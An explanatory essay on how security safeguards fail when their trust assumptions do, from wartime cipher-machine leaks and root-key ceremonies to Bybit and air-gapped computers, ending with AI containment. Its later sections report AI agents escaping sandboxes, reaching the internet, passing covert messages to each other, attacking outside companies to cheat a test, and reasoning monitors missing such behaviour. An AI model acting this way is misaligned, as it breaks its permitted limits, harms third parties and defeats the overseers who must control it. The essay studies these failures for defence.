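The US Army and Navy relied on one-time tapes for their main teleprinter networks during the same war. An electrical mixer, the 131-B2, combined each character of a message with a random one from the tape. Bell Telephone had sold the mixer to the military and assured them it was secure. According to NSA's declassified history *TEMPEST*, a Bell researcher happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer advanced, and these spikes revealed the message.

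The army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals outside a laboratory and told Bell to show that it could be done. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps cryptographic centre across the street. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they produced roughly 75 percent of the text the centre had been processing. The tape was sound, but its security relied on the false assumption that an eavesdropper sees only the ciphertext.

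Bell then built a shielded and filtered mixer, but it overheated, was hard to maintain and could not be fitted in the field. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each centre. This zone extended only about 50 feet in each direction, so the engineers on Varick Street would have been outside it.

After the war the people involved went home, the army dispersed or destroyed the files, and everybody apparently forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read plain text from the same type of mixer a quarter of a mile down a signal line. New rules told stations to control the area within 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals masked one another, or obtain a waiver. The history calls the 200-foot distance "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations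 could maintain, and officials had no hard evidence that interception was impractical beyond it.

Every other cipher machine the Americans tested also radiated. In one attempted fix, engineers made all of a teleprinter's relays operate together, so each character produced one spike instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Foreign governments seem to have known about such leaks too. In 1962, an officer in Japan found a concealed antenna about 100 feet from his small cryptographic centre, and it was gone by the next day.

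The Venona analysts needed many years to read some of the Soviet messages encrypted with reused one-time pads, while Bell's engineers needed only an afternoon to recover text from signals leaking from a one-time-tape cipher machine. Such a leak reveals the message without any need to break the encryption, so a stronger attacker would probably look for one first.

### The key at the top of the internet's address book

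The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Since 2010, computers have been able to check that nobody has forged these translations by following a chain of digital signatures that starts with a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, uses the key in formal ceremonies about every three months, at a site in either California or Virginia.

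Volunteers from the internet community share control of the key with ICANN's staff. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate PTI (which operates the key) or Verisign (which maintains the root zone). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers, seven recovery key share holders and 12 backups.

| Holder | What each one has | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
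| Cryptographic officers, seven for each site | A key to a deposit box that contains a smart card | Any three of a site's seven can activate the signing device |
| Recovery key share holders, seven in all | A smart card with one share of a recovery key | Any five can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups |
| Safe controllers, two staff members at each ceremony | Access to one of two safes | Together they can reach the signing devices and the deposit boxes |

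An officer acting alone could not use a deposit-box key, because the box is inside a safe in a guarded building. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires at least 13 people at a ceremony, including an outside auditor, and the organisers try to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three cannot take part. The design relies on these locks and witnesses. The PIN gives the smart cards almost no protection, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every card and publishes it.

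The officers' threshold counts approvals. The signing device contains the whole key and works only when three cards have been inserted, so a thief who could extract the key would not need the officers. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that, to make extraction difficult, the device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering. The recovery holders do have true shares, as in Shamir's scheme, but their shares rebuild the key to an ordinary cipher that protects the backups.

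Neither threshold would stop an adversary who can factor large numbers, because the root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key and its public half is available to everybody. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if somebody derives the private key, the operators are to choose a suitable algorithm and key length, generate a new key and publish it. Replacement would take time. ICANN notes that computers following the automated update process must observe a new key for 30 days before they trust it. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace RSA with elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could also break.

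#### What has gone wrong at the ceremonies

The publicly known problems have concerned access to the key, not theft. In February 2020, a safe's lock failed during routine maintenance the day before a ceremony in California, and a locksmith needed two days to drill into the safe instead of the expected few hours. The ceremony could still go ahead that weekend because three officers were able to stay longer, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers.

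Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reports that the organisers had also considered drilling out the boxes. They made nine months of signatures at once instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

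The internet's root stayed signed throughout, but for that ceremony the staff of one organisation and its affiliate had everything they needed to use the key. The ceremony met the threshold of three cards, but that threshold assumes that independent people control the cards, and in this case they did not.

IANA's disaster procedure makes this exception permanent. If the officers cannot attend before the existing signatures expire, staff may drill open the deposit boxes while filming and documenting the process. The officers therefore cannot veto a signature, but they can make bypassing them slow and conspicuous. This should deter an employee who fears being caught, but it would do less against an adversary who needs one forged signature and doesn't care who finds out afterwards.

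Splitting the recovery key also creates ongoing work, because each holder must prove once a year that their share is still safe. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that if more than one share goes missing, the operators will start planning to split the key again. They could still recover the key with two shares missing, but not with three, so this rule leaves little margin for further losses.

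Staff also depart from the script in small ways at most ceremonies. An officer writing for the regional internet registry LACNIC described the 57th ceremony, in 2025, as the first in two years without an exception to the script. ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years, but after the 2018 replacement, the pandemic and then new hardware delayed the next one until October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, states that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

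### Two people for every nuclear weapon

The US Department of Defense's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand.

To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre must turn keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a retired centre as a museum, a second centre normally had to send its own launch command, so one rogue crew could not launch a missile by itself.

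These controls apply to the people who handle the weapons, not to the person who orders their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can authorise a nuclear strike and does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. Two-person control protects against an unauthorised launch, but not against somebody deceiving the president into giving a valid order.

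The best-known failure in handling nuclear weapons shows that extra people help little if they all hold the same false belief. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to a base in Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Several teams should have checked the missiles, but Air Force investigators found that staff at both bases had stopped following the required procedures. No attacker was involved, but these lapses would have greatly helped one who wanted to move a weapon unnoticed.

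No unauthorised nuclear launch or detonation is publicly known. This is encouraging, but governments keep secret many details of the controls and some of the incidents that would show how well they work.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, locked itself out of the encrypted results of its 2025 election. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. This prevented any two trustees from colluding to read the ballots, as the IACR intended.

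Two trustees supplied their parts. The third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, so the association could not obtain the result. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that the association started a new election on 21 November with the same candidates and voters, and replaced Yung, who had resigned as trustee. The new election needed only two of the three trustees to obtain the result.

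The secrecy guarantee held, but the assumption that all three trustees would keep their keys did not. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Ben Adida, who developed Helios, told the *New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part even for the world's best cryptographers.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off between secrecy and availability. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2 percent chance of losing their key and a separate 2 percent chance of being willing to misuse it. If a count requires all three trustees, one lost key prevents it, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. Collusion also requires all three, so its chance is only 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent.

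| Trustees needed | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that enough trustees collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Under these assumptions, moving from three of three to two of three makes a lockout about 50 times less likely and collusion about 150 times more likely. It also gives up the association's original aim, because any two trustees can now read the ballots. Schneier (2025) discusses the change in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and one of his readers, Clive Robinson, suggested three of five instead. Under that rule, two trustees still could not have colluded to read the ballots, and the election would have survived the loss of two keys, but the association would have had to find two more people to trust.

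The right balance depends on which failure people can repair. The IACR could repeat its election within weeks, so it could accept the risk of a lockout to keep the ballots secret. ICANN cannot let the root signatures expire without disrupting the internet, so it allows its staff to drill open the deposit boxes. Permanently losing a key might be acceptable or even welcome if the key would release a dangerous AI, but it could be disastrous if the key were needed to shut one down.

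The IACR called it "technically impossible" to obtain the election result. That is true for the IACR with its present computers, but the Helios voting system relies on public-key encryption, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could compute the missing key and count the votes.

### A transaction that looked like another one

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction with their own keys. On 21 February 2025, the approvers signed what appeared to be a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The request actually gave thieves control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

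The thieves compromised a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and used it to alter the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed the staff the transfer they were expecting. Their separate signing devices received the real request, but displayed it in a form that people could not easily interpret. The thieves had not forged a signature or stolen a signing key, and no approver had betrayed Bybit.

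The scheme kept its guarantee that nobody could move the money without enough approvals. But it also relied on the trust assumption that the approvers knew what they were approving, and they did not. One or two more required signatures would probably not have helped, because the extra approvers would have looked at the same page. This was a common-cause failure, like the shared deception in the five-approver calculation.

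The nuclear two-person rule is stricter on this point because it requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong procedure. Bybit's approvers could not do this with the tools they had. A person who decoded the request on a separate machine, using software from a different supplier, would have had a good chance of noticing that it was not an ordinary transfer. That check would have taken a few minutes for each large payment.

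The attack required skill and patience but no superhuman ability, and it didn't involve persuading anyone. An AI that controlled what its overseers see on their screens would be in the same position as the thieves, without having to break in.

### Threshold software with a missing check

Bybit's approvers each signed separately. Other companies use threshold signatures, which the holders of a split key produce together. In August 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed BitForge, a group of flaws in widely used threshold-signature software. More than a dozen cryptocurrency wallet providers used affected versions.

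A group smaller than the threshold was supposed to learn nothing useful about the key. The proof of this holds only if every participant shows that certain numbers it contributes have the right form, and some of the software did not check this. A dishonest participant could therefore supply malformed numbers and eventually obtain the entire key, so an attacker needed to compromise only one of a wallet's computers rather than several.

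Fireblocks told the providers about BitForge before announcing it publicly, and several of them, including Coinbase, had already fixed their software by then. The affected methods dated from 2017 to 2020, so companies had relied on some of them for years. The flaw that Cramer reported in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol had gone unnoticed for even longer, but that protocol was mainly theoretical, whereas BitForge put customers' money at risk.

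An error of this kind is hard for users to detect. The software produces valid signatures, the holders keep their shares safe, and everything appears to work until somebody sends the malformed numbers. AI systems that can find such errors will probably help whoever uses them first. Defenders have an advantage because they can search before they deploy the software.

### Which assumptions failed, and which failures come to light

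| Case | Guarantee | Trust assumption that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venona | Perfect secrecy | Each page of key protects one message | The Americans read some cables and exposed spies |
| One-time-tape mixer | Perfect secrecy | The eavesdropper sees only ciphertext | About 75 percent of the text recovered in a test |
| Root key, April 2020 | Three independent officers must take part | The officers can travel | Staff acted for them, and signing continued |
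| Minot, 2007 | Several people check each weapon | The people carry out the checks | Six warheads went unnoticed for 36 hours |
| IACR election | No two trustees can read the ballots | Every trustee keeps the key | The IACR had to repeat the election |
| Bybit | Several people must approve a payment | The approvers see the true request | Thieves took about $1.5 billion |
| BitForge | Fewer holders than the threshold cannot get the key | The software makes every check in the proof | One bad participant could get the key |

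None of these failures required solving a hard mathematical problem like the one that protects RSA. Only Venona required much mathematical skill, and even it depended on a weakness the Soviets had created. Greater intelligence would have helped the attackers mainly to find a false assumption sooner, or to make a true one false, as the thieves did at Bybit.

The cases also differ in whether the defenders could have known that an assumption was false. The IACR knew that people lose keys and could have arranged for a spare trustee. Bybit's staff could have checked the transaction by another route. The Soviet clerks could not have discovered the duplicate pages no matter how careful they were, and the Signal Corps learned of the flaw in its mixer only because a researcher happened to glance at an oscilloscope.

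People hear about failures more often than successes, because a pad that stays secret or an approver who refuses a bad request is seldom reported. These seven failures therefore do not show how often such systems fail. The public also does not hear about every failure. The Bybit theft and the missing election key came to light at once because anyone could see that the money had moved or that the result was missing, but eavesdroppers have good reason to keep quiet. The American government did not disclose Venona until 1995, about 50 years after it began reading the cables, and it kept the wartime mixer's leak secret even longer.

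The root-key ceremonies are unusual because both their successes and failures are on record. Nobody is known to have stolen or misused the key in the first 57 ceremonies. If each ceremony carried the same independent risk, and if any theft would have come to light, that record would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 5 percent per ceremony. It also reflects only the attackers who have tried, and nobody knows how many have or how capable they were.

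## Field cases of isolated computers

The device that signs with the internet's root key never connects to a network. Armed forces and power companies isolate some computers the same way, and AI companies now try to isolate the machines they use to train and test their strongest models. Isolation can fail because people wrongly believe it is in place, an intruder or an AI breaks through it, or staff open it to move data. Nearly every publicly known attack on an air-gapped computer relied on data that people carried across the gap. In the AI incidents of 2026, the isolation was either missing or too weak.

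### Four grades of isolation

A software sandbox runs a program on an ordinary computer but lets it use only the files and functions that the surrounding software allows. A virtual machine is a stronger version that imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. In both cases, the physical computer may still be online.

A filtered network lets a computer connect only to approved services, such as a store of software updates. The filter needs the right rules, and every approved service needs to be safe too, because a service with its own outside connection can become a way out.

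A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end of a fibre, a detector at the other, and no path back. Software cannot reverse the link because it cannot make the detector emit light. A power station can use one to send readings to head office without letting anyone outside send commands back. But a useful AI must receive questions and send answers, and two one-way links in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way connection.

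An air gap removes the network connection altogether, leaving only what people carry and whatever physical signals escape.

| Grade | What can cross | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Whatever the surrounding software allows | That software has no exploitable flaw |
| Filtered network | Traffic to and from approved services | The rules are correct and the approved services are safe |
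| One-way link | Data in one direction | There is no other path |
| Air gap | Whatever people carry, and stray signals | People carry nothing harmful, and nobody picks up the signals |

### Data that people carried across

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an attack across an air gap. It reached the control computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this. Stuxnet could spread on removable drives, and a plant employee or contractor probably brought it in unknowingly. Its makers could not count on reaching it inside the plant, so they had to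 write all its instructions in advance.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known sets of malicious programs built to communicate across an air gap. It counted 17 over 15 years, including four discovered in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives, ran on Windows and carried out espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. Most depended on drives that moved between an infected online computer and an isolated one. In the rarer cases with no online computer, the evidence suggested that someone on site was helping the attackers.

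About half of these programs could only send data out, so the attackers could not update them or give them new orders. Most of the others accepted only a few fixed commands. The attackers therefore had to guess beforehand what they would find. This would be less of a problem with a program that could make its own decisions.

In 2023 the security company Kaspersky described malware that had used removable drives to copy files from isolated computers at industrial organisations in Eastern Europe. In 2024 ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had used USB drives to target isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and at a government body in the European Union.

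ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack that used the light, sound, heat or radio signals from the laboratory tests, although some have been alleged. Much of the reason is probably that an ordinary drive is more convenient. A drive that copies 100 megabytes per second can copy a terabyte in under three hours, whereas the fastest laboratory signal would take decades to send it. The drive also needs no receiver nearby.

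This is weaker evidence about a determined attacker than it appears. Security companies find new malicious software largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET notes that several of the 17 had been active for many years before anyone exposed them, and a program that used no drive might leave even less to find. The count also covers only malicious software, so it leaves out listening for signals that machines give off by accident, which the concealed antenna in Japan in 1962 suggests governments do.

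ESET advises blocking the routes that attackers are known to use before worrying about exotic ones. That is sensible for an organisation with a limited budget, but defenders whose opponent might be able to use any route need to do more than control drives.

### Isolation that was never in place

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

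Anthropic's first report on the matter, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was available.

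Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic searched its records in July only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had detected nothing. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, which dated from January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Companies run so many tests that behaviour this rare will still occur if the barrier is missing.

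The mistaken belief that the tests were sealed off also weakened other safeguards, which made this a common-cause failure. Anthropic left out the filters it puts on released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do and thought they couldn't reach anything real. It did not monitor the tests in real time. The models were less cautious because they had been told that everything was simulated, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

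Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but it changed its assessment in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. It concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing their task. Claude Mythos 5, which published the harmful package, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the situation, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

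Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

An attempt to connect to the outside from within each test environment before the test began could have revealed the open connection. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how well isolation holds against a capable AI, but they do show how easily an organisation can believe in a barrier it has not tested.

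### Isolation that AI models breached

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

The models worked in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. OpenAI had made one exception so that the models could install software: they could reach an internal service that fetched packages from outside. Agents, meaning copies of a model working on their own tasks, found flaws in this service that let them reach the internet. They also used the service as a covert channel to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

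The first message appeared on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both that month, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant those signs were. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 55 days after an agent first reached the internet.

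Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The agents were trying to cheat on a security test, not to gain their freedom. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly thought the test required more. So a model can put heavy pressure on its barriers without wanting to escape. An impossible task and plenty of time may be enough, and giving models an acceptable way to stop trying would probably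 reduce the pressure.

OpenAI's incident is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's of what AI can do to a barrier. Claude went through an open connection and mostly used basic techniques, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them. But they defeated a filtered network with an exception in it. The publicly described incidents of 2026 show that AI can breach the weaker grades of isolation, but none of them tested the strongest, a computer without any network connection.

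A second breach followed on 20 September. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

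A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a much shorter limit for alerts about serious breaches. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### The rules that followed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July breach. After the September breach, it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that now apply. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail.

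Models in development now train without a live internet connection, behind three layers. A sandbox limits what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. In August the company had already adopted the principle that no single compromised program or service should be enough to let a model out. The package service had violated that principle. On the scale of isolation described above, this setup seems to be a tightly filtered network with sandboxes inside it, since the boundary consists of network and cloud controls.

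OpenAI uses its own strongest models to attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models' findings include ways to escape from strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. KSL reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that month. Finding flaws this way is far better than learning about them from a victim, but barriers that engineers had deliberately strengthened still had holes, and testers can report only the holes they are able to find.

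The other main change is a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, so an attacker who disables the system only stops the model.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. In September the alert took 12 minutes, so even a stop that worked perfectly would have left the agent online for nearly 13 minutes, long enough to send out many passwords and keys. A stop system also works only on computers that its owner controls, so it would not reach a copy of a model that had already left them.

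In its November document, OpenAI concedes that for models still in training, it can't yet rely on alignment alone, meaning a model's own disposition to behave as its developers intend. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July breach showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company therefore depends on both isolation and monitoring during training.

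### What full isolation costs

Even partial isolation is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models that once searched the live internet now use a stored copy of the web. A stored copy goes out of date, and a model can't use it to practise tasks that depend on real websites responding. It also doesn't limit what the model learns about the world, which advocates of input boxing want to restrict.

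Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, during which the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Too much isolation is also risky, because people may learn how a model behaves only after they release it. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that one of its models, built to work alone for very long periods, behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

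A full air gap also makes updates harder. In the decade before ESET's review, Microsoft patched more than ten critical Windows flaws of a single kind that programs on removable drives could exploit. An isolated computer gets such a patch only if somebody brings it in, usually on the sort of drive that the patch protects against. Weekly updates mean 52 deliveries a year, each of which could bring in something harmful, while yearly updates may leave known flaws open for months. Using a new write-once disc for each delivery and destroying it inside would at least keep that disc from carrying data back out. An ESET researcher said air gapping is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems or poor employee habits.

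The isolation also has to end before anyone can use the AI for ordinary work. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that passes a safety review moves to internal use, where it can reach the internet, the staff's messaging system, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on the company relies mainly on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring, so the strict barriers protect against a model only while it is least useful.

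An organisation could keep an AI behind an air gap permanently and let people take out its answers and use them. Suppose the AI writes a 10,000-line program to run a water-treatment plant, and an engineer takes it out on a disc and installs it. The AI's instructions now control the pumps. If the program contains something harmful, the air gap hasn't kept it out of the plant, because the engineer carried it across. Natanz had the same weakness, since the people who moved drives around had no reason to think they were carrying anyone else's instructions.

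Checking the output takes away much of the benefit of having the AI. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour needs about 33 hours for that program, and might still miss a flaw the AI had hidden well. Mathematical proofs are much easier to check, as are simple proposals such as a new pump setting, which an engineer can test within known safe limits. A fully isolated AI is therefore most useful when people can state exactly what a good answer looks like, and least useful when they want its help because they can't judge the answer themselves.

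## Arguments about whether these safeguards would hold a superintelligence

No superintelligence exists, so nobody can test a safeguard against one. The proofs, laboratory tests and field cases each cover part of the question, and the rest depends on argument. The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the most developed case that some safeguards could work, though they call it a hypothesis. *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's outline of its work on advanced AI, still asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain such a system.

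### Delay and exposure instead of certainty

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to treat a superintelligence as they would any other attacker, by assuming that its abilities, though extraordinary, have limits. They divide the work into four parts. Primitives are building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, such as a one-time pad or a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Protocols set out how the primitives work together, for example who holds the pad and when they burn each page. Practices keep the protocols usable for the people who follow them. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do.

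These categories help locate a failure. The Soviet pads were a sound primitive, but their makers broke the protocol by issuing pages twice. The US Signal Corps used its one-time tapes correctly, but its threat model did not include an eavesdropper across the street.

In the RAND scenario, AIvan starts by finding keys that Alice and Bob have stored, and is inventing new physics by the end. The defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt post-quantum algorithms and finally turn to the one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect these layers together to "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, because each one uses up the attacker's time, computing or energy and gives the defenders another chance to notice. They do not claim that the last layer is certain to stop AIvan.

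The RAND paper treats people as a side channel, since an AI that cannot break the encryption might persuade someone to get around it. Persuasion can fail, and a person who refuses can raise the alarm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the RAND paper and describes that paper's aim as forcing a superintelligence to rely on attacks that have a significant chance of failure or detection.

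A good chance of detection is worth a lot against an attacker who has to keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, a 20 percent chance of failing in a way that exposes the attacker, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone catches it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percent. Without detection, it would succeed sooner or later.

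The calculation assumes that an attack ends once it is detected. When an OpenAI agent got online in September 2026, monitors caught it within minutes, but staff took hours to stop it. An AI can also wait to act until it has one plan that is very likely to work. The defenders then never see the early failures that would have warned them, and they can infer little from years without an alarm.

### Safeguards that people already defeat

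A critic of the RAND paper objects that people have already beaten most of the safeguards it recommends. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, an attacker can talk a guard into opening a shielded room, and a slow link can still carry a password. The critic argues that we should therefore expect a superintelligence to beat these safeguards too.

The field cases support this as a description of how organisations behave, but they don't show that the underlying limits fail. Nobody has decrypted a message protected by a random pad page that was kept secret and used once, and Stuxnet probably needed a person to carry it in. An organisation that let nothing cross its air gap would have kept Stuxnet out, although few organisations could work that way for long.

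The critic also doubts that there will be time to improve the safeguards if AI advances quickly. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* how slowly such improvements spread. Engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. But the world has built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations, and few people want to start again.

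Peterson and colleagues suggest growing secure systems inside the existing ones, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. This approach takes decades, and they do not expect a major breach to speed it up, because frightened organisations would probably spend even more on the established methods that had just failed.

AI may shorten the wait. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites a 500,000-line program that was moved to another programming language in under two weeks. But replacing equipment in power stations would take much longer, and someone would have to check that the new software contained nothing harmful.

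The RAND paper is mainly about protecting infrastructure from an AI that attacks it, not about keeping an AI in a laboratory, and there is a lot of infrastructure to protect. Peterson and colleagues cite estimates from the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the US power grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage. If an attacker had the same 4.8 percent chance of getting into each of 100 sites, and being detected at one did nothing to protect the others, its chance of getting into at least one would be above 99 percent. That chance would be much lower if the sites shared their alarms.

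The critic still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the idea. Gatekeepers won some of the AI-box games, and an AI that must persuade several people is less likely to succeed. Protecting the targets would also help against every dangerous AI, including one a criminal runs from downloaded weights, whereas a box protects only against the AI inside it. This seems the best reason to pursue the RAND approach, even for someone who doubts it would hold a superintelligence.

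### A gate that enforces signed rules

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, claim much more than RAND does. They argue that their design would withstand an AI with "infinite intelligence", which knows every detail of the system and always finds the best attack. In a self-driving car it would work like this:

1. The AI has no direct connection to the steering, motor or brakes. It sends its commands to a separate computer, the controller.
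2. A program on the controller, the rule enforcement module, checks each command against a set of rules. If the AI asks for a sharper turn than the rules allow at the current speed, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted turn.
3. Transport experts write the rules, and an official signs them with a private key kept in a USB device. The signing computer stays offline, and the system can require signatures from any M of N officials.
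4. When the controller starts, a security chip checks the signatures on its operating system and on the module, and the module checks the signature on the rules. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails and the altered software or rules do not load.

This is a version of the simple gate, whose designers need to understand the gate but not the AI behind it. Wang and colleagues prove that every command reaching the car is acceptable, given three assumptions: the AI and the car run on separate devices, the AI cannot physically attack the hardware, and people can write adequate rules. Under the third assumption, some set of rules makes every corrected command acceptable, so the proof only has to show that the controller is running the signed module with the signed rules.

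That part of the proof fails against an unbounded adversary. The official signs a hash of the rules, a short fingerprint of the file, and the proof assumes that two files with the same hash are identical. No hash function that shortens files can guarantee that. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ hashes of 256 bits, so each hash belongs to 2⁷⁴⁴ of those files on average, and a signature on one is valid for all of them. Only the difficulty of finding two such files prevents an attacker from exploiting this. Wang and colleagues dismiss these collisions as astronomically improbable, which is right for accidental ones, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

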